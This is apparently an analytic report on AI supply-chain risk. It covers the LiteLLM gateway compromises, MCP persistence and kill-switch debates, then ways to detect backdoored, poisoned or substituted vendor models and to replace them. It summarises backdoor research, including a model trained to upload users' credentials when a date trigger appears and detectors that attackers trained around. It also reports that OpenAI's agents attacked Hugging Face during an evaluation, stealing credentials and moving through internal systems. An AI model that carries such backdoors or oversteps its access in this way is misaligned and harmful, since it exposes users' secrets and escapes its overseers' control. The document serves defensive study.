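An attacker can also leave something on the customer's side that restores the connection. In October 2026, Forever Security reported that a planted file could register a lasting MCP server in a coding agent's settings. Deleting the file would not be enough, because the agent could reconnect to the server the next time it started.

An engineer cleaning up after such an attack has to check the settings of every agent that may have opened the file, remove any server that nobody approved, and replace the credentials that server could reach. This is easier if the company keeps a copy of the approved settings where the agent can't change it. Backups also need care. CISA told agencies to label and isolate backups of the affected Orion versions so that nobody would accidentally reinstall the backdoor. Its Ivanti procedure, however, had agencies save a device's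 settings and reload them after the reset, which on a coding agent could restore the attacker's server.

### Whether kill switches miss the point

The same dispute has reached the US Congress, where two members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require AI companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. Smith (2026), an executive at the analytics company ThoughtSpot, rejects the idea of a kill switch but considers containment still viable in *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, published in November.

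SC Media's *A 'kill switch' law only makes sense for a worst-case scenario* argues that by the time anyone uses the switch, the model has already acted, and that the underlying fault is that it had more access than anyone intended. It calls for systems that automatically revoke an agent's access as soon as its behaviour breaks policy. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that AI runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that somebody would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

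These are good arguments against relying on a button that stops a model. They have less force against severance, which includes automatically revocable access and knowing where the AI runs, as well as switching a component off. The critics and the planners therefore agree on more than the word "dead" suggests.

Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* explains that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system. Somebody must check whether the payment is still pending and try to stop it in that system. The article also reports the NCSC's advice that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and interrupt the links between agents and the machines running their models. But no plan can recall a payment that has gone through if the recipient won't return it, so planning doesn't replace approving payments beforehand.

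Customers have another reason to prepare if the supplier can shut a model down. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio tells ITPro that workflows could stop overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to be at greater risk, because they are likely to depend on the same few models. A supplier's emergency shutdown would cut them off without notice, even if their own systems were sound.

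### Timing a complete removal

Better measurements could show how much planning helps. The public record consists mostly of deadlines and announcements. CISA set dates by which agencies had to disconnect, but those dates don't show how long agencies took. For Drift, 41 days passed between Salesloft's first notice and the end of Mandiant's investigation and remediation, but that period covers the supplier's clean-up, not any customer's.

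A useful figure would be the time from detection to verified removal. This period would start when someone at the company first had reason to suspect the component, and end when the company had confirmed by testing that the old credentials no longer worked, that restarting its systems did not bring the component back, and that work could continue without it. The company should also report how long the attacker was inside before detection, because fast removal helps little if the theft has already gone on for five months.

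After the Drift theft, hundreds of companies had to disconnect the same product within the same few weeks. If each had published how long it took and whether it had rehearsed, researchers could have compared those that had rehearsed with those that hadn't. Companies that rehearse probably also have larger security teams, so a fair comparison would match companies by size and number of connections. If those with a rehearsed plan finished in six hours and the others in six days, the retailer would have a strong reason to spend its free day practising. If both groups lost most of their time waiting for the supplier to tell them what had happened, the retailer would do better to limit what its database password can access.

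## Does a shared gateway contain a compromise or spread it?

A gateway can make it much faster to cut off a compromised component. If ten applications send every model and tool call through it, an engineer can block a hostile tool server for all ten with one rule, and a single set of logs shows which applications used it. The applications need only internal keys, because the gateway keeps the vendors' real ones. But the gateway holds ten vendor keys, reads the traffic of ten applications, and stops all ten if it fails. Supporters and critics of gateways mostly agree on these facts, but disagree about whether the benefit of containing problems in the applications outweighs the harm when a problem starts in the gateway.

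Much of the evidence concerns LiteLLM, an open-source gateway from the company BerriAI that gives applications one interface to more than 100 model providers. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found it in roughly a third of the cloud environments in its data. Developers can run LiteLLM as a separate gateway or install it as a library inside an application, and attacks can affect the two uses differently.

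LiteLLM (2026) presents its gateway as a single control plane for models, agents and MCP servers, which ties access, spending and audit records to whoever made each request. A gateway also translates requests into each vendor's format, so an application can change vendors with little rewriting. With a gateway, applications may also not need the vendors' own libraries, which attackers can compromise. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including Mistral's library for calling its models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the gateway was unaffected because it calls Mistral over the web without the library.

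### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an Aqua Security scanner that checks software for known flaws and that many projects run automatically before each release. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, an intruder stole an access token from Trivy's build system in late February. Aqua disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes Aqua's explanation that the intruder could have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials.

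On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious Trivy release. It also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system. The genuine scan still ran and gave normal results, so users saw no sign of trouble.

LiteLLM's release system downloaded the Trivy scanner without pinning its version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name two other causes: every step of the release ran in one shared environment, and permanent publishing credentials were stored there. The scanner could therefore read those credentials, although it had no need to publish LiteLLM.

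On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. LiteLLM's public source code did not contain the malicious code. Both versions collected passwords and keys. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when an application loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. In 1.82.8 it also ran whenever Python started, even for an unrelated program.

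Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, found the problem by accident. He was testing an MCP plugin for the code editor Cursor, and the plugin had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. A mistake in the malicious code made it start so many processes that they disrupted his machine. Trend Micro thinks the theft could otherwise have continued for days or weeks.

A public report on GitHub followed, and somebody apparently tried to bury it in comments. *SUPPLY CHAIN ATTACK* (2026), an anonymous write-up, counts 88 comments from 73 accounts within 102 seconds. That figure deserves caution, but the tactic is worth planning for. A company trying to confirm an incident may find the public thread unreadable, and an attacker who has taken over a maintainer's account may post false reassurances there.

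PyPI quarantined both versions, which stopped new downloads. The same day, several projects that depend on LiteLLM, including MLflow and CrewAI, proposed changes to exclude the bad versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the March incident says that its hosted service was unaffected, as was its official gateway image, because the image's dependencies were pinned. So the attack mainly affected LiteLLM installed as a library. A company that ran only the official image kept its keys, but one whose developers had installed LiteLLM separately in ten applications could have lost ten sets of keys.

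### How long, and how many

Published accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, which is consistent with the quarantine time of around 11:25 UTC in HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Trend Micro gives about three hours, measured in one place from publication and in another from the first reports, and the anonymous account puts the quarantine at 13:25. The two quarantine times are exactly two hours apart, so one may be a local time mislabelled as UTC, though this is a guess. The shorter figure seems more likely because LiteLLM dealt with PyPI directly, although LiteLLM also had an obvious interest in reporting a short one.

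Customers should check a longer period than either. LiteLLM's warning covers installations up to 16:00 UTC, by which time LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages. A company's own mirror might also keep supplying a file after PyPI has withdrawn it. The search scripts on LiteLLM's page cover only 08:00 to 12:44 UTC by default, so a company that changed the date but not the hours would miss more than three hours of the warning period.

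The download figures differ even more. SuperAlign gives 47,000, while TechRadar's *Top LLM PyPl package compromised to steal user details* says the number is unknown and repeats claims of up to 500,000. Trend Micro puts LiteLLM's ordinary traffic at 3.4 million downloads a day. At that rate, downloads across all versions would total about 94,000 in 40 minutes and 425,000 in three hours. So 47,000 is plausible for the shorter period, but 500,000 looks too high even for the longer one.

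These figures may overstate or understate the number of victims. Automated builds inflate them, as they do MCP's download counts, and a mirror may store a package without running it. But a single download may end up in an image that runs on a thousand machines.

The stolen data are better evidence. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive from the March theft and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. But a company's domain might appear there only because one of its suppliers had a login. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, makes the stronger claim that over 2,500 organisations were affected. Press reports named one company, the data firm Mercor, as a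 victim.

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) advises anyone who ran the malicious code to replace every credential the affected program could reach, starting with those that can publish code, access build systems, read shared secrets or create infrastructure. Publishing credentials should come early because a thief can use one to reach another project's users, as happened when the compromise spread from Trivy to LiteLLM.

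### The second compromise

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade report, lists a private repository, signed images, a publishing method that needs no stored PyPI password, and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. Yet LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0 on 21 October 2026. This time the attack also reached the public gateway images.

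LiteLLM first suspected that the attackers had taken engineers' tokens from an internal gateway's logs. But its final analysis traces the attack to a configuration file that entered a public repository on 27 May, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). The file contained the master key to an experimental agent platform. The team noticed the exposed keys and marked them for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October the attackers used it to enter the platform and take a GitHub token from the organisation's owner, which gave access to every repository. At the start of the week of the malicious release, LiteLLM had also relaxed its approval rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release, and the attackers had stolen tokens for both steps.

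This supports the critics of gateways, because one forgotten key gave access to a shared platform that held a much more powerful credential. It also shows the limit of the repairs made after March, since the attacker didn't need to steal a publishing password. The pipeline would publish whatever the attacker put through it.

Security companies spotted the release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but PyPI distributed it for an hour and 44 minutes. Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. About four and a half hours after the data left victims' systems, the thieves began testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could use. LiteLLM's private release for enterprise customers was unaffected. The Japanese company GMO Flatt Security says a three-day hold on new packages protected its users, according to ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる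 LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026) ("Credentials stolen just by starting Python").

An attacker may be able to compromise a gateway without a malicious release. In February 2026, Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 294 accepted the default master key, which is effectively public.

### Hosting platforms and third-party routers

A platform that hosts tool servers concentrates credentials in much the same way. The 2025 flaw in Smithery, for example, affected thousands of servers that the platform hosted for unrelated operators. Customers of those servers had no Smithery token to revoke, so they could only disconnect the server, replace any credentials they had sent to it, and wait for Smithery to fix the flaw.

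A model router is a gateway that forwards each request to one of several vendors, often choosing by price or availability. If a third party runs it, the customer has the risks of a gateway without control over its settings. The router has to decrypt a request to forward it, so encrypting the connection to the router doesn't stop a dishonest operator from copying the conversation or altering the model's reply. If the retailer's agent receives a reply requesting a refund to an unfamiliar card, the application can't determine whether the model or the router produced that request, so it has to check the card against the order. Buying directly from the vendor would remove the router from the path.

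### Ten keys in ten places, or in one

Suppose a company has ten applications, each with its own vendor key. An engineer needs 30 minutes to find an application's key and learn how to revoke it, then another 10 minutes to revoke it at the vendor. If a gateway holds all ten keys, she needs those first 30 minutes only once. Each application then has an internal key that works only at the gateway, where she can cancel it in moments.

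| What the attacker compromises | Each application holds its own key | The gateway holds all ten keys |
|---|---|---|
| One application | 1 vendor key, 40 minutes | No vendor keys, one internal key |
| A library in all ten applications | 10 vendor keys, 400 minutes | No vendor keys, ten internal keys |
| The gateway | Does not arise | 10 vendor keys, 130 minutes |

Let *a* be the yearly chance that an attacker compromises a given application on its own, *l* the chance of a compromise through a library that all the applications use, and *g* the chance that the gateway is compromised. The expected number of vendor keys lost in a year is 10*a* + 10*l* without the gateway and 10*g* with it. The gateway therefore reduces the expected loss if *g* is less than *a* + *l*, which is 3% if *a* is 2% and *l* is 1%.

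How a company updates its gateway can push it over that limit. In October, the public image labelled "latest" was malicious for 154 minutes. A gateway that fetched this image once a day at a random time had an 11% chance of getting the malicious version, while one pinned to an earlier image had no chance. The company with daily updates would have been safer with ten separate keys, unless its applications were also unusually exposed. The company that pinned its image may well benefit from its gateway.

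The October attack also gives a rough deadline for revocation. Suppose a malicious release steals the keys as soon as it appears, and the company learns of it when PyPI removes the release 104 minutes later. If the thief starts testing keys four and a half hours after the theft, the engineer has 166 minutes to revoke them. With a gateway, she can revoke all ten keys in 130 minutes. If the malicious library is in ten separate applications instead, she can revoke only four keys in time. Ten teams working at once could finish within 40 minutes, if the company can reach them all. If the company doesn't learn of the theft until the next day, the thief has had time to try all ten keys, with or without a gateway.

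These sums leave out two harms. A compromised gateway also exposes the conversations of all ten applications, and revoking the keys doesn't undo that. Once the engineer revokes the keys, all ten applications stop until she installs new ones. If she puts the new keys into a gateway that the attacker still controls, she will repeat Aqua's mistake.

A gateway therefore seems worthwhile for a company with ten applications and someone to look after it. The retailer, with one agent and one model vendor, would gain much less. It could set a spending limit with the vendor instead and avoid running another component that reads every message.

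### Gateway designs that lose less

Short-lived vendor keys limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy. If a key had expired after 15 minutes, a copy stolen in October would have been useless long before the thieves began testing. This protection is available only if the vendor issues such keys. As with the retailer's email token, it works only once the thief no longer controls the component.

Keeping the keys in a separate store helps against a thief who reads the gateway's database or files. LiteLLM encrypts the vendor keys in its database, but Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* (2026) found that an attacker who takes over the host can also get the secret that decrypts them. A better arrangement is to have a small program on another machine add the vendor's key to each outgoing request, so that the gateway never holds it. An attacker in the gateway could still send requests through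 that program, but only at the rate it allows and until someone stops the program. The company would have to protect this program especially well, which should be easier because it does so little.

The gateway's logs need as much protection as the keys. In March 2026, a few days before the malicious releases, LiteLLM disclosed that a logging fault could write callers' keys in plain text to logs that administrators and monitoring staff could read. A gateway should remove credentials before it writes to the log, and the company should count the log store as part of the blast radius.

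A company can also run two gateways with five keys each. Under the same assumptions, a compromise of one exposes five keys and takes 80 minutes to deal with. This helps only if the gateways have separate master keys and don't install the same update on the same day, so the company should update one and wait before updating the other.

Finally, important applications need a tested way to bypass the gateway and connect directly to a vendor when the gateway is down or suspected of being compromised. Ordinary faults alone justify this. In September 2026, a memory fault in LiteLLM repeatedly brought down one customer's gateways over three days, causing thousands of requests to fail. The bypass key should be stored separately and kept disabled at the vendor until needed, because an active key outside the gateway avoids all the gateway's limits. Testing should involve turning off the gateway and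 confirming that the application still completes a real task.

The bypass also needs its own code path. If the application calls the vendor through the LiteLLM library, a malicious release could affect both the bypass and the gateway.

The October attack could provide much better evidence on these designs. Its code tried to extract vendor keys from gateway databases, but researchers at the security company Socket caution that this doesn't prove the attackers succeeded, Help Net Security reports. Among companies that ran the malicious release, investigators could compare those that kept their keys in the gateway's database with those that kept them elsewhere. For each company, they would need to know how many keys were stolen, how many the thieves used, and how many hours passed before the company had revoked them all. They would also need to know how often attackers compromise gateways compared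 with the applications behind them. If gateway compromises proved rare and companies usually revoked the keys within the first few hours, that would favour putting the keys in one place. If most victims needed days, the number of keys in each gateway would matter more than how easy they were to find.

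## Can a customer tell that a vendor's model has been compromised?

A company that can revoke its vendor keys in two hours still has to know when to revoke them. With LiteLLM, customers could check for a bad version number. A vendor's model may have no version number that reveals a compromise, since its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can change while its name stays the same. The customer would then have to judge from the model's behaviour or rely on other people's reports.

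At least four things can go wrong:

| Case | What happened | What the customer may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | The vendor trained the model on material that an attacker had planted | Nothing until a trigger appears |
| Altered weights | An intruder or employee changed the finished model | Nothing until a trigger appears, or a general change in behaviour |
| Substitution | The vendor, or a router in between, answers with a different model under the same name | Somewhat worse or differently worded answers |
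| Honest fault | A bug affects the software or machines that run the model | Erratic answers, perhaps only for some users |

Poisoning, alteration, substitution and an honest fault can look alike from outside. The retailer would want to disconnect quickly if somebody had poisoned or altered the model. Substitution is mainly a reason to complain about price and quality, and an honest fault may only require waiting for a repair.

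### Backdoors planted in training

A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a date. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues described "sleeper agents", models they had trained to produce harmful text after cues such as a stated year. Safety training did not remove the behaviour. Those researchers controlled the training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) instead tested what an outsider could achieve by adding a few documents to the training data.

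Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, but the extra clean text gave it no protection. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training that adapts an existing model. The attack's success rate there hardly changed when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

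This makes poisoning by an outsider plausible, since 250 web pages are easy to write, but it doesn't show that an outsider could make a commercial model steal data. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model Souly and colleagues tested was much smaller than today's leading ones.

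*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the retailer's situation. The researchers fine-tuned two small Qwen models on conversations in which an assistant runs commands for a user. When the date in the model's instructions reached 2026, the model made the correct tool call and added another that uploaded the user's credentials. It did this on at least 99.6% of requests with this trigger, and its replies almost never mentioned the upload. The larger model's average score on 18 benchmarks barely differed from the original's. No version trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired a reliable backdoor. The attacker in this experiment publishes the model and controls all its fine-tuning, so the results apply more to a dishonest publisher than to somebody planting web pages.

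### Detectors that need the weights

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scanner relies on two weaknesses of backdoored models. They tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so a tester can get them to repeat some of them. A trigger also produces unusual patterns in a model's output and in its attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each word affects the others. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 backdoored models, missing about one in eight, and raised no false alarms.

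Khilar's own method examines the weights without running the model, which is safer if the model might do something harmful. It compares the suspect fine-tuned model with the original and with a few clean fine-tuned versions, then looks for words to which the suspect model has become unusually sensitive. It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But Khilar also trained backdoored models to evade the method, as a real attacker who had read the paper could. The method found none of their triggers, and the backdoors still worked every time.

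Even an imperfect detector can help an investigator work out what sort of trigger to look for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a public copy of a sleeper agent whose trigger was a deployment marker. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them set off the backdoor.

According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, Microsoft's scanner needs a model's weights and its tokeniser (the program that splits text into units for the model), so the retailer can't run it on a model it reaches only through an interface. The retailer can ask the vendor whether it scans its models, and how long before release. A clean scan would be mildly reassuring about poisoned training data, but would give no assurance that an intruder hadn't altered the weights after the scan.

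### What cryptography rules out

Better detectors may not reveal a compromised model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable in practice if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

Their more general result uses a digital signature, like those that publishers put on software. The attacker builds the signature check into the model. Any input with a valid signature gets the answer the attacker wants, and all other inputs get the normal answer. A customer who can only send questions would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the model misbehaves. The proof assumes that nobody can forge one in a reasonable time. The result applies to any machine-learning model that the attacker can rebuild.

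The other result is stronger but applies only to certain learning methods that start from randomly chosen features. An attacker who tampers with the random choices can plant a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that some mathematical problems are hard to solve, and it does not cover the large language models that vendors sell.

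An attacker who can only poison the training data may have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues, in Khilar's summary, that a model can learn a trigger from examples only if the trigger is learnable, and that someone with the weights can then reconstruct it. If that is right, undetectable backdoors are mainly a danger when someone inside the vendor's systems builds them. The retailer still couldn't rule out a backdoor by asking questions, but it could notice what the model does when the attacker uses the backdoor.

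### Whether the interface serves the model it names

A vendor can save money by answering some requests with a smaller model or a compressed copy of the advertised one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats detecting this substitution as a statistical problem, in which the auditor collects answers from the interface and tests whether they could have come from the advertised model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a way to check whether an API serves the open-weight model it claims to. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the model many times on the same prompt, scores those answers along with the API's answer, and checks where the API's answer ranks. Every rank is equally likely if the API serves the same model, but some ranks come up too often if it serves a substitute. In one experiment, where a compressed version of Google's Gemma-2-9b-it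 supplied a varying share of the answers, the test detected substitution more reliably than two earlier tests did with the same number of queries. The experiment doesn't show how often vendors substitute models.

A dishonest vendor can make detection harder by replacing only a few answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers this the hard and commercially relevant case, because the vendor saves money while most answers remain genuine. An honest vendor can also look dishonest if its randomness settings, hidden instructions or serving software differ from what the auditor assumes, and vendors usually don't document these. *API-TAIL* therefore tries to allow for a range of honest settings, using only the text of the answers.

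Both tests need the weights of the advertised model, so they suit a customer who pays a hosting company for an open-weight model. If the vendor keeps its weights private, the retailer can save a large set of answers when it approves the model and compare later answers with them. The comparison may reveal a change, but it can't show why the answers changed or whether the vendor served the right model to begin with.

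### Five weeks of unexplained faults

An honest vendor may take weeks to recognise a fault in its own service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that made its Claude models worse that summer. Starting on 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Users complained in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic made the first bug worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, that bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

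Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began. On 9 September, Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted the company's public notice of the Sonnet fault. A customer who relied on that notice would have learned of the problem five weeks after it began. A 12 September entry on the incident's status page, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had found the causes.

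Anthropic's own tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms differed between platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A customer with access through two platforms could send both the same prompts. If the responses get worse on only one, the fault is probably in how that platform runs the model, and the customer can use the other in the meantime.

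### What a fixed test set can detect

The retailer could run its own test, a fixed set of customer questions with known correct answers that it sends to the model every week. How many questions it needs depends on how small a decline it wants to notice. For two independent sets of answers, the number in each is roughly

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))]² ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

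where *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of correct answers before and after, and *p̄* is their average. The constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real decline.

| Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Prompts needed each time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | About 140 |
| 95% | 90% | About 435 |
| 95% | 93% | About 2,210 |
| 95% | 94% | About 8,160 |

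A test with 435 prompts is affordable, and reusing the same prompts may reduce the number somewhat. But the test would have missed the early weeks of Anthropic's fault, when 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, because only three or four of the 435 prompts would have been affected. Even in the worst hour, the overall score would have fallen by five points only if the misrouted requests were wrong more than a third of the time. Substitution is similarly hard to detect. If a substitute model scores ten points worse but answers only a tenth of the requests, the overall score falls by one point.

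Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of one, 52 weekly tests will produce two or three a year, and about half of those will look like improvements. The retailer should repeat any test that shows a decline before treating it as evidence.

A test set of ordinary prompts will almost certainly miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. Suppose one ordinary prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger. A set of 435 prompts then has about a 0.4% chance of including it, and the retailer would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance. Even if one of the 435 set off the backdoor, the score would drop by less than a quarter of a point. If the attacker chooses a phrase that customers never use, the chance of including the trigger is practically zero.

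Two changes would make the test more useful against backdoors like the one in *SilentCall*. The retailer could run it with future dates, which takes almost no extra work. It should also compare every tool call with the expected ones. Pallakonda and colleagues found that the malicious call accompanied the correct one at least 95% of the time, so a compromised model would pass a test that checks only whether it made the correct call.

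### What a hash could prove after the Hugging Face break-in

Customers who download models can check the files, but a break-in at Hugging Face, the most widely used platform for sharing open-weight models, showed that they may learn little from this about whether a model has been compromised. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company during what OpenAI (2026) describes as a model evaluation. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents used a malicious dataset to run code on the platform's machines, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems.

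Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models and says the company verified that its published packages and container images were clean. It advises users to replace their access tokens but doesn't explain how to check a downloaded model. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised release doesn't prove the intruder lacked the access to make one.

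Suppose a firm downloaded a model on 1 July and recorded the hash of each file. If the files on the platform today have the same hashes, they have not changed since. A firm that first downloaded the model on 14 July has no earlier hash of its own. The platform can supply one, but an intruder who could replace the file might also have replaced the listed hash. The firm would need a hash from somewhere else, such as a signed statement from the model's maker or a copy that another user downloaded before 9 July.

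The comparison should cover the configuration and code as well as the weights. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that the security company Zafran found flaws in a popular library for loading models. One flaw let an attacker change a model's configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the safety check and the download, run code on the user's machine, and then change the configuration back. Anyone who inspected the model's public page afterwards would find nothing wrong. Hugging Face fixed the library in May, so users also needed the current version.

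A matching hash doesn't show that a model is safe. The publisher in *SilentCall* could release its backdoored model with a correct hash and a valid signature, and every customer's copy would match.

The retailer has no file to check, but if its vendor hosts an open-weight model, it could ask for the hash of the file that the vendor loads. Some processors can sign a record of the software and files they are running, which would make the vendor's answer easier to believe. These checks would help detect a substituted or later altered file, but not a backdoor that was there from the beginning.

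### Signs a customer can act on

The clearest reason to disconnect is a vendor's notice that an intruder reached its models or the systems that run them. The notice may come late, as Anthropic's did for an accidental fault, or understate the problem, as Salesloft's first one did, so the retailer should also watch for reports from security researchers and other customers. Complaints about worse answers were the earliest sign of Anthropic's bugs, but a few complaints are weak evidence about any popular service. They are more useful when they are specific, come from unconnected customers and start at about the same time.

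Changes in tool use are the best sign the retailer can observe for itself. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that needs no access to the model. A small classifier examines each tool call before it runs, and a language model then judges whether the conversation justifies the most suspicious ones. Across 10,007 calls, the monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. All the malicious calls were the same upload command, so the perfect score may not extend to other attacks. If the same false-alarm rate applied to the retailer's 200 emails and refunds a day, staff would have to examine three or four false alarms daily.

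Simpler rules may suit a narrow job better. The retailer's agent should never refund a card that wasn't used to pay for the order, email anyone unconnected with the order, or call a tool that the task doesn't need. An application can check all of this without knowing anything about the model. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. These checks answer part of that objection, because the retailer knows which actions would hurt it even if it doesn't know the aim.

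An unusual tool call may also come from planted text, including tool poisoning, with the model unchanged. An engineer can check by replaying the request with the tools disconnected and any outside text removed. If the model still attempts the same call, the model or its settings are the more likely cause. If it doesn't, planted text is more likely, although the removed text could have contained a backdoor's trigger. The engineer should not use the suspect model to analyse its own logs. Tool monitoring also misses harm done only through words, such as telling customers they have no right to a refund, so someone should read a sample of conversations.

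Vendors could make these signs much more reliable. A contract could require the vendor to notify customers within a day of any suspected access to the weights, and to give them a dated record of changes to the model, its filters and the software that runs it. Anthropic has promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. If it published the results, customers could compare them with their own.

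Customers could also pool their tests. Twenty companies that each send 435 comparable prompts together have enough (8,700) to detect a fall in score from 95% to 94%, which none of them could reliably detect alone. A trade association could collect the scores without seeing anybody's customer data, and warn members too small to run a test themselves.

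## How quickly can a vendor's model be replaced?

A customer that disconnects a vendor's model needs a replacement, and finding one can take far longer than revoking an access key. People disagree about how much longer. Some think models are interchangeable because they all take and return text, so a customer that uses a common interface can change vendors by editing a name in its settings. Others think that prompts, tests, stored data and approvals tie a system to one model, and that replacing these is most of the work of switching.

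The best-documented cases are political or commercial cut-offs. No organisation appears to have publicly described a large disconnection over a compromised vendor model. Most of the evidence therefore comes from customers who could safely keep using the old model while they looked for a new one.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model authorised for the Pentagon's classified work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Fortune (2026) that its leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised how much they depended on one supplier. Anthropic wanted terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that such uses were already prohibited and that it must be free to use the software for all lawful purposes. Talks failed, and on 27 February President Trump ordered the government to stop using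 Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Military Times dates this to 3 March and CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* to 5 March. The Pentagon memo, dated 6 March, gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products from every system, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Only the chief information officer could grant exemptions, which required a plan to reduce the risk and were limited to critical work with no viable alternative. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using the products on Pentagon work.

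This was milder than Hegseth's first statement, which barred contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic "effective immediately". CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reports that lawyers expected contractors such as Lockheed Martin to comply even though the ban might fail in court. Lockheed said the impact would be minimal, but this is hard to assess without knowing how much it used Claude.

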